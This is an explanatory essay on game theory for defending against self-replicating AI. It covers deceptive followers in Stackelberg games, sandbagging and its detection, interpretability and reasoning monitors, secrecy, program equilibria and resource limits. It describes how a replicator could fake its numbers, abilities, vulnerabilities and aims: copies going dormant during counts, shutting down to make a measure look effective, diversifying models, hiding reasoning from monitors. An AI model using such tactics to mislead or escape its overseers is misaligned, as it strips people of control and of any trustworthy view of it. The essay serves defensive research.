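Staňková and colleagues illustrate the doctor's method with a simulated prostate cancer that contains three kinds of cell. Most need testosterone from the patient's body, so hormone deprivation suppresses them. Others make their own testosterone, which the drug abiraterone prevents. The rest don't respond to either treatment. The doctor, who doesn't know the proportions, gives a short pulse of each treatment, lets the tumour recover in between, and measures how far the blood marker PSA falls.

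In one simulated tumour, PSA falls from 1.0 to 0.5 under hormone deprivation but only to 0.7 under abiraterone. Few of its cells make their own testosterone, so the doctor can rely on hormone deprivation with pauses. In another simulated tumour, PSA falls to 0.6 under hormone deprivation and to 0.5 under abiraterone. Many more of its cells make their own testosterone, so the doctor needs both treatments.

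The doctor can trust these responses because a cell responds by living or dying. A sensitive cell can't decide to survive, and a resistant cell that died to mislead the doctor would leave no descendants to benefit.

Suppose that 1,000 copies of a replicator are on a company's network, and that 300 of them would lose access if the company changed its passwords. As a test, the company changes the passwords and counts the copies for a day. If the other 700 copies keep running, the count falls to 700. If 600 of those 700 shut down for the day, the count falls to 100, and the company concludes that changing passwords removes 90% of the copies. It may then rely on password changes instead of looking for something that works on the other 700.

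The replicator loses one day's work by 600 copies when it uses this trick. If the company had kept counting for a month, the replicator would have lost 30 times as much work, and if the copies had stayed off for good, the company would have got what it wanted. Short pulses suit a doctor because they give resistant cells little time to spread, but a planner also loses the least work by faking the results of short tests.

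### Numbers, abilities, vulnerabilities and aims

A planner could falsify four things about itself, each of which would lead the defender into a different mistake.

| What the replicator falsifies | Example | The defender's likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Its numbers | Most copies lie dormant during a count | Starting containment too late or stopping it too early |
| Its abilities | Copies fail at a task they could do | Leaving open a route that it thinks they can't use |
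| Its vulnerabilities | Copies shut down when a harmless measure begins | Relying on a measure that doesn't work |
| Its aims | Copies act as though they valued different targets | Guarding the wrong machines |

A replicator can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, because it can fail a task on purpose but can't complete a task that is beyond it. The defender therefore learns more from a success than from a failure. The replicator can also hide real vulnerabilities or pretend to have others. It might start reserve copies to replace those a defensive measure removed, so that the defender thinks the measure failed and abandons it.

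An AI system could also hide an ability without meaning to mislead anyone. It might object to a task and do it badly instead of refusing. Anyone who judged it by that task alone would underestimate it.

A defender could look for deliberate underperformance by giving the system matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If the system does much worse on one version, it can probably do more than it showed there. But a system that held back equally on both would show no gap.

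### Teaching the defender false aims

A leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to choose its best policy. If it doesn't know them, it can try one policy after another and infer them from the follower's responses. Researchers have designed efficient ways to do this in security games, but most assume that the attacker responds honestly.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits either target while it is unguarded. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B. A defender that knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time and B the rest, so attacking either target earns the attacker 0.75 on average. The defender can then make the attacker prefer A by guarding A very slightly less, which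 keeps its own average loss at about 0.25.

But suppose the attacker behaves throughout as though A were worth only 1 to it. The defender learns to divide the guard's time equally. The attacker hits A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender's loss doubles to 0.5.

Dividing the guard's time equally is also what the defender would do if it knew nothing about the attacker and planned for the worst. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, no lie serves the attacker better than one that leads the defender to its worst-case policy, which the defender could have computed without learning anything.

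*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to leader-and-follower games in general. One of its examples fits an invented story about a replicator on a network where the defender can slow it down. The replicator can stay or leave for another network, which is worth α to it. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Replicator stays | Replicator leaves |
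|---|---|---|
| Defender slows it down | 1, 0 | 0, α |
| Defender leaves it alone | 0, 1 | 0, α |

If the defender slows the replicator down for a share x of the time, staying is worth 1 − x to the replicator, so it stays as long as 1 − x is at least α. The defender's best policy is x = 1 − α. If α is 0.2, the defender gets 0.8 and the replicator gets 0.2.

Suppose the replicator pretends that its α is 1. It leaves whenever the defender slows it down at all, so the defender can't get more than 0. If the defender then sets x to 0, the replicator stays and gets 1. This takes some luck, because the defender gets 0 from every policy and has no reason to prefer that one. The replicator can do almost as well without luck by pretending that its α is 0.99. The defender's best policy is then to slow it down 1 per cent of the time, which gives the defender 0.01 and the replicator 0.99.

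To keep up this pretence, the replicator must sometimes leave when it would rather stay. Suppose the defender looks for the highest x that the replicator will accept by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. At the first test, x is 0.5. An honest replicator stays and gets 0.5, so the defender tries 0.75 next and eventually closes in on 0.8. A lying replicator leaves and gets only 0.2, but as it keeps leaving, the defender tries 0.25, 0.125 and so on. After six tests the liar has earned 1.2 and the honest replicator about 1.57. At the seventh test x is down to 0.008, so the liar stays and moves ahead, with 2.19 to 1.77. A myopic replicator would stay at the first test and so never reach this gain.

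### How far a lie can go

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a deceptive follower can bring about exactly those outcomes that give the leader at least its guaranteed value. An outcome is the leader's policy together with the follower's response. In the network example, the guaranteed value is 0, so the replicator can take nearly everything.

The lower limit follows from the definition, because the leader would switch to its worst-case policy if it expected less than its guaranteed value from what it had learned.

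To see why everything above the limit is possible, suppose the follower wants the leader to choose a policy X. It responds to X with an action j, and to every other policy with whatever action hurts the leader most. Against the most harmful response, no policy gives the leader more than its guaranteed value, so X is the leader's best choice as long as X and j together give it at least that much. This works like a threat, but the follower doesn't have to convince the leader that it would act against its own interests, because the leader believes the follower prefers the harmful responses.

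A careful leader might notice that no fixed set of payoffs could produce such a pattern. Most of the proof shows how the follower can avoid being detected this way. The follower invents payoffs under which its gain from certain other actions is exactly the leader's loss, while j is attractive only where it gives the leader no more than X does. It then plays its best response to these payoffs, so it looks like any other self-interested player. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can compute these payoffs efficiently. Except in games with certain ties, it can also make the leader's choice unique, as it did in the example by posing as 0.99 instead of 1, and can keep the resulting loss as small as it likes.

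The follower will choose the outcome it likes best, which isn't always bad for the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would normally defect and get −2. If the follower pretends that it would cooperate with a leader who was certain to cooperate, the leader does best to cooperate, and each gets −1.

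### Keeping up the act

The attacker in the security games keeps acting on its false payoffs even after the defender has settled on a policy. Gan and colleagues assume this to keep the model simple, and acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by switching to its true payoffs at that point.

If the replicator can stop pretending, the guaranteed value no longer limits the damage. In the earlier inspection game, the replicator could act as if inspections deter it, then spread fast once the defender relied on them. The defender would then get less than its guaranteed value. It will notice and change its policy, but a population that doubles every few days may do its damage before then.

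A population may find it harder than a single player to keep up a consistent pretence. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving the wrong response in a test, at least one would do so in 63 per cent of tests. But copies of the same model would probably not slip independently, so they might all keep up the pretence or all make the same mistake. Defenders would have a better chance of finding inconsistencies with copies that had lost contact before the population agreed on what to pretend.

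The theory also ignores the follower's losses while the leader is learning, because it assumes this period is short compared with the time that follows. A defender can weaken that justification by making the follower keep up the pretence for longer or lose more while doing so.

### Policies that expect lies

A defender can discourage deception by deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of behaviour, allowing for the possibility that the behaviour is faked. Gan, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a defender that can patrol one of two conservation areas at a time. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher either values area 1 much more highly or values the two areas equally, and the defender thinks each case equally likely. In the first case the defender should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, and in the second it should divide its patrols equally. Against an honest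 poacher, its average payoff would be 0.25. But a poacher who prefers area 1 can behave like one who doesn't, so the defender always divides its patrols equally and gets 0.

The remedy is to replace the equal patrols with slightly unequal ones. When the poacher seems to value the areas equally, the defender patrols area 2 very slightly less than area 1. A poacher who really values them equally attacks area 2 and loses nothing by it. An impostor must also attack area 2 to keep up the pretence, and would be better off behaving honestly. The defender's average payoff is then 0.2475, 99 per cent of what it would get from an honest poacher.

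Gan and colleagues prove that even coming reasonably close to the best such policy is NP-hard in general, although the problem becomes manageable when the follower can be one of only a few types. For security games, the other paper gives an efficient method for any finite list of types and a rougher method for when the defender has no list.

In that paper, Gan and colleagues also tested their policies on random security games. Ignoring deception usually reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. They then added one more possible attacker, whose gains exactly equalled the defender's losses. The other attackers could pose as this one, and a defender that ignored this possibility did much worse. The best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. A defender facing an AI replicator would probably be in the second situation, because it could hardly rule out that the replicator was purely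 hostile.

### Learning slowly from a patient opponent

A defender can also discourage lies by waiting before it uses what it learns. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, analyse a leader that acts only on responses at least D rounds old. A follower that lies today gets no benefit until D rounds later. Suppose payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, and the follower gives each round γ times the weight of the one before. Everything it could gain from the lie is then worth at most

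γᴰ/(1 − γ)

to it today, so it won't sacrifice more than that to mislead the leader. The formula in the paper gives the delay that keeps this sacrifice to 0.1 or less:

| Weight on the next round, γ | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 691 |
| 0.999 | 9,211 |
| 1 | No delay is long enough |

The leader must still tolerate small lies, and much of the paper is about learning methods that do. The researchers imagine an intermediary who releases the follower's responses late or in batches to keep the leader from reacting too soon.

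A doctor needs no delay, because γ is zero for a tumour cell. Against a patient replicator, the delay could be impractical, since 691 rounds at one a day take almost two years. More rounds a day wouldn't shorten the wait, because the replicator would then discount less between rounds. The defender can keep containing the copies during the delay, but only with a policy it hasn't yet adapted to them. If that policy fails, a population that doubles every five days grows nearly 700-fold in 47 days.

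Haghtalab and colleagues point out that γ can also reflect a follower's uncertainty about whether it will still be there for later rounds. A defender that removed a random tenth of the copies each day would therefore make each copy less patient, but only if the copy cared about its own survival. A copy that cared about the population's success would still lie today to benefit copies that didn't yet exist.

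*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies followers that are as patient as the leader. In one well-known case, the leader is a seller who repeatedly offers an item to a buyer, the follower, who always values it at the same unknown amount. The seller gains nothing by learning and can do no better than charge the best one-off price every time. If it tried to learn more, the buyer would refuse good offers to bring later prices down.

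A small change to the game makes learning worthwhile. Suppose the item is equally likely to be worth 8, 35 or 96 to the buyer, and the seller can charge only 22, 40, 61 or a random mix of these. The buyer must accept or refuse before seeing which price came up. The best fixed policy has an average price of 35 and earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller does better to charge 61 first and lower the average to 35 only if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 still accepts at first, because refusing would give up a gain of 35 in the first round to save 26 in the second. The seller therefore earns 26.2 per round.

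Albert and colleagues prove that, when followers' payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. The result requires that the game last long enough and that the leader have no action that is always best. In their proof, the leader keeps to its ordinary policy until the last round and only then uses what it has learned. To mislead the leader, a follower would have to give inferior responses in all the earlier rounds and could benefit only in the last.

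A defender could watch a replicator for a long time before carrying out a single, carefully aimed purge. But the more copies the purge would destroy, the longer the replicator has reason to mislead the defender about its state. If it loses 10 copies a week by pretending, and would lose 1,000 in the purge by being honest, the defender would have to watch for more than 100 weeks before honesty became the better choice for the replicator.

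The defender also has to be committed to waiting. Economists have found that when a leader can't commit itself, workers or firms may produce less than they could, because good results now would bring higher demands later. They call this the ratchet effect. A replicator would have a similar reason to hide what it could do if it expected the defender to act on any weakness as soon as it appeared.

Albert and colleagues add that learning generally doesn't help a leader that aims for the best worst-case result. So a defender that only wants to secure its guaranteed value has little reason to study the replicator's aims, and lies about those aims can do it little harm.

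### Evidence the replicator does not supply

A replicator's lies are most effective when the defender has no other source of information. Cancer doctors are also looking for more sources, although tumours don't deliberately deceive them. Staňková and colleagues mention tumour DNA and tumour cells in the blood, computer analysis of scans, and focused ultrasound, which makes a tumour release molecules that indicate what kinds of cell it contains. In a preclinical study, these molecules accurately reflected the mix of cells in the tumour.

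The equivalent for a replicator would be evidence from outside the machines it controls. The number of copies is probably the easiest thing to check, since copies can't run without memory, computing power and electricity. Dormant copies use little computing power or electricity, but they also do little while dormant. Hidden abilities are harder to detect, and may appear only when the replicator uses them.

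A defender can't measure aims directly, but it can sometimes measure what they depend on. In the network example, the replicator gained by exaggerating how much the other network was worth to it. The defender could examine that network. If it found that α was at most 0.3, it could slow the replicator down 70 per cent of the time and ignore any behaviour that suggested a higher value. The replicator would then have no reason to keep pretending, so it would stay, and the defender would get 0.7.

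## When the defender hides its policy or models the replicator in return

A replicator can fake its responses, but it is software, and a defender that has the same software can study it in ways that no doctor can study a tumour. The defender can also anticipate the replicator, and might be better at it. If so, the defender could regain much of what it lost to an opponent that plans.

### A copy in the laboratory

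A defender could model the replicator by running its own copy. The models that copied themselves in the Palisade and Anthropic experiments have weights that anyone, including a defender, can download. Unlike a doctor, who can give a patient a course of treatment only once, the defender could run its copy thousands of times in a simulated network and record what the copy does when the passwords change or half the machines go offline.

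The defender could also look inside its copy. A language model represents what it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction requires a description that carries more information about the activation. When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

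Copies of one model may make the same decisions, so a flaw in the laboratory copy may be a flaw in all of them. The program that beat KataGo learned to win by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and a defender could train an attack against a replicator in the same way.

Shared flaws are most useful to a defender that wants to remove every copy. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and a measure has a 90 per cent chance of working on any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, about 100 copies survive, and the chance that none does is practically zero. If the copies are identical and the measure works on all or none, there is a 90 per cent chance that none survives. The average number of survivors is 100 in both cases, but in the first case, if the survivors double every five days, there will be 1,000 copies again in about 17 days. Doctors rarely have the advantage of shared flaws when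 treating a large tumour, because a few of its cells usually differ in ways that let them survive the treatment.

### What the copy leaves out

A defender can lack access to a model even when the model's own developer is helping. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) recounts that the outside investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found nothing in the published reports to suggest that anyone had read the model's internal states. A defender facing a replicator in the wild might not even know which model it was, or whether someone had retrained it.

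A defender that has the replicator's weights may still fail to predict it, because copies with the same weights can behave differently. A defender that tested a fresh copy of the small models in Anthropic's experiments, without the notes left by earlier copies, would have badly underestimated the later generations.

A replicator that expected the defender to look for shared flaws could also make its copies differ. If it used several unrelated models, and the defender had a 90 per cent chance of finding a working measure against each, the defender's chance of removing them all would fall below half with seven models (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). But the replicator would need to obtain and run all seven, and the weaker ones would plan less well.

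The laboratory copy may also behave differently if it suspects a test. A defender could detect that suspicion by reading the copy's internal states. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal for one kind of cheating, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. But a defender cannot use that signal to predict what a replicator will do next.

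In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, does not yet consider its tools for reading internal states reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted away from its original aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms and now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

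A defender could instead read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Which side is easier to read

The defender, meanwhile, is often an open book.

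| | What the other side can learn in advance | What is harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Laws, contracts, published safety plans, standard procedures for handling break-ins | Dates of random inspections, unannounced tools, what officials will do under pressure |
| Replicator | The weights, if the model is a public one, and how a copy behaves in simulation | Notes and instructions, the number of copies, the outcome of random choices |

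AI companies publish target dates for some of their plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal, set in February 2026, of building a system by 1 January 2027 that is as good as all the company's outside testers combined at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic finished in October, so an adversary that had planned around the published date would have been wrong by almost three months. A law is a better guide for an adversary, because it takes effect on a stated date and may take years to change.

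### When hiding pays

A defender could make itself harder to predict by publishing less about its policy, but a policy can't deter attackers who can't see it. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when hiding is the better choice. In its example, a police station protects three districts with either one or two patrols each day, with equal probability. An attacker who strikes an unguarded district gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If the district is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything.

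Suppose first that the police show how many patrols they have and commit openly to a policy. With one patrol, they divide its time equally between A and B and lose 6 on average. With two, they cover A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, which cuts the average loss to 1.5 wherever the attacker strikes.

Now suppose the second patrol always wears plain clothes. The attacker sees one patrol every day and can't tell whether there is another. It does best to strike A or B, which brings it 3 on average over both kinds of day, compared with at most 2 from C. The police know this, so on days with two patrols they guard A and B all the time and lose nothing. On days with one patrol they still lose 6.

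The answer changes if the police gain 8 by catching the attacker in C:

| Payoff to police with two patrols | Open commitment | Second patrol hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the attacker in C is worth 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Catching the attacker in C is worth 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Openness is better for the police in the bottom row because the visible cover on A and B makes the attacker willing to go to C, where the police would most prefer to face it. An attacker that doesn't know about the second patrol stays with A and B.

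Guo and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, a defender that hides its patrols never does worse than one that openly commits to them. This is because commitment earns nothing extra in such games, and an attacker that doesn't know the defender's strength can't fit its attack to it. They also generated random games in which the defender's payoffs were partly the reverse of the attacker's and partly unrelated to them. Hiding did better on average only when the reversed part had a weight of more than about 0.93, so even a modest amount of shared interest favoured commitment.

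If a replicator wanted only to do damage, the defender would be close to the zero-sum case, where hiding its policy is better. The inspection game is far from zero-sum because both sides prefer a small, quiet population to uncontrolled spreading under inspection, and there the defender gains by revealing its policy. A defender that doesn't know which kind of replicator it faces could publish its policy but hide its means. For example, it might announce that it will purge any replicator it finds, but keep its tools, traps and thresholds secret.

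Hiding the policy has two weaknesses. In the model, the police can conceal a patrol but can't invent one, so secrecy doesn't help a weak defender. Secrecy also fails if the replicator is reading the defender's messages, as some of Conficker's opponents feared its author was doing.

### I think that you think

When both sides predict, each prediction gives the other side something new to predict. In the game with two servers and one guard, a defender that considers only the servers' values guards A. An attacker that expects this hits B. A defender that expects the attack on B guards B, an attacker that expects that defense hits A, and a defender that thinks one step further guards A again.

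Real reasoners stop anticipating each other after some number of steps, and economists call theories about where they stop level-k models. A player does best by reasoning exactly one level above its opponent. A defender that guards B because it expects an attack there loses nothing if it is right, but loses 3 if the attacker has thought two levels further than it supposed. The safe policy loses 0.75 on average, so the defender should act on its prediction only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

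Random choices stop the cycle. If the defender guards A three times in four and the attacker hits A one time in four, neither can gain by predicting the other's policy. The defender would then learn only the odds of an attack on each server from its laboratory copy, and knowing them wouldn't help. The copy helps against a replicator that makes mistakes, as KataGo did, but it can't make a careful one short-sighted again.

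Knowing the replicator's actual next move would be worth much more. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players (2023)* studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run a copy of the other and learn its next move. With two servers, this would save the defender the whole 0.75 per attack, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.75 to run the copy. But if the replicator chose using random numbers from its own machine, the defender's copy would draw different numbers and might choose the other server.

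If the defender runs a model of the replicator, which runs a model of the defender, and so on, the calculation never ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program for the prisoner's dilemma that avoids this problem. With a small probability, it cooperates without running its opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs that program and cooperates only if the opponent does. If the probability is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, the chain of programs is 20 long on average.

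With three players, each program would have to run the other two, and the number of runs would grow faster than random stopping could end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they agree on when to stop. An outbreak with dozens of defenders and several replicators would have no obvious source of shared random numbers.

### Players that read each other's code

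A player that can read its opponent's code can also make its own behaviour depend on that code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined a game in which each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and every program can read the others. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other. The two programs then cooperate, and neither player has a reason to switch, because a different program would meet defection and do worse.

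Tennenholtz proved that programs like these can support any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. In the purge game, they could support a truce in which the company tolerates the copies and the replicator retreats to a few unimportant machines, for payoffs of 3 and 2. This truce is ordinarily unstable, because the company would gain by purging and the replicator by holding out. With the programs in place, the replicator would hold out if the company broke the truce, and the company would purge if the replicator broke it, so neither could get more than 1 by breaking the truce. The theorem does not imply that the players will choose the truce, because similar programs could also support the outcomes in which one side gets 4 and the other gets 1.

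The proof assumes that the players agree on a programming language, that every program finishes running, and that the programs compare their texts exactly. Two slightly different versions of the matching program therefore defect against each other. To avoid this, researchers have looked for programs that respond to an opponent's behavior rather than its text. Some simulate the opponent, and others search for a mathematical proof of how it will behave. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria (2022)* reports that different proof-searching programs cooperate with one another.

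Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Surprisingly, two copies of it defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs. If the program can search only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because proving that the opponent will defect takes more than 10 characters. With an AI replicator there might be no proof to find, since Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

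The defender fits this theory even less well. Critch and colleagues apply it to institutions because one company can read another's bylaws. But the people who apply bylaws can misread them, make exceptions or resign, and nobody can run a government ministry repeatedly to see what it does. Critch and colleagues mention other research on players that have only partial knowledge of how each other decides, which is closer to how institutions deal with one another. That research assumes that all the players are rational and know this about each other, an assumption that Critch and colleagues think may be unrealistic.

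A replicator could therefore find it easier than a company to prove what it will do, and this could sometimes help it. One reason to doubt a replicator's threat is that it may have a hidden way to back down. If a defender could read the copies well enough to rule this out, it would have to take the threat seriously. Better tools for predicting replicators could thus help a replicator take the lead, but they would also make its promises more believable, and a truce depends on those promises.

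### Limits that no prediction removes

However well a replicator predicts its defender, it has to run on something, and a plan can't stand in for memory or electricity.

The models that plan best need so much memory that they can run in few places. Nolan reports that some of the leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model that size would fill more than 30 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and are mostly in data centres. Air and colleagues write that a leading model that went rogue would also first have to steal or recreate its own weights. The models that can run almost anywhere are much smaller and less capable. Zhou and Freeman report that in Anthropic's tests, one with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

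A replicator running on household devices would also plan slowly. At the speed of the 15 television boxes in Anthropic's test, a plan of 10,000 tokens would take seven hours. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that even a network the size of Kimwolf, which criminals built from more than two million infected devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a defender could match the whole network for $120 an hour. When the defender and the replicator model each other, the side with the data centre can run far more simulations per day.

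A replicator could get around this by running its reasoning on other machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, copies on weak devices relied on infected machines with graphics processors to reason for them. Those machines are a good target for the defender, because removing them or cutting the links to them leaves the other copies unable to plan or anticipate what the defender will do.

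Bandwidth limits how fast a replicator can spread without attracting attention. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would take almost three hours to send it, or more than a day at a tenth of that speed. Stanciuc notes that internet providers could spot large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate. A replicator that foresees this can send the files more slowly, but then it spreads more slowly.

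Energy and money limit a replicator less on stolen devices than on rented ones. If each television box uses 5 watts, two million of them use 10 megawatts, over 300 times as much as 40 H100s at their rated power. But that electricity use is spread over two million households, at about 4 kilowatt-hours a month each, and few would notice. A replicator that rented its chips would need about $26,000 a year per chip at $3 an hour, and somebody could trace or freeze the payments.

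The defender has limits too, so when it starts matters a lot. Suppose it can find and remove 100 copies a day, and the population doubles every five days. The population grows by about 14 per cent a day, so at 720 copies, growth replaces the 100 copies the defender removes each day.

| Copies when the defender starts | Time to remove them all |
|---|---|
| 360 | 5 days |
| 650 | 17 days |
| More than 720 | Never, at this rate of removal |

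A single copy would take about 47 days to reach 720. Doubling the number of copies the defender can remove each day would raise the limit from 720 to about 1,440, which the population would reach only five days later. A replicator that expected the defender to start early could hide, but hiding well usually means spreading more slowly, which gives the defender more time.
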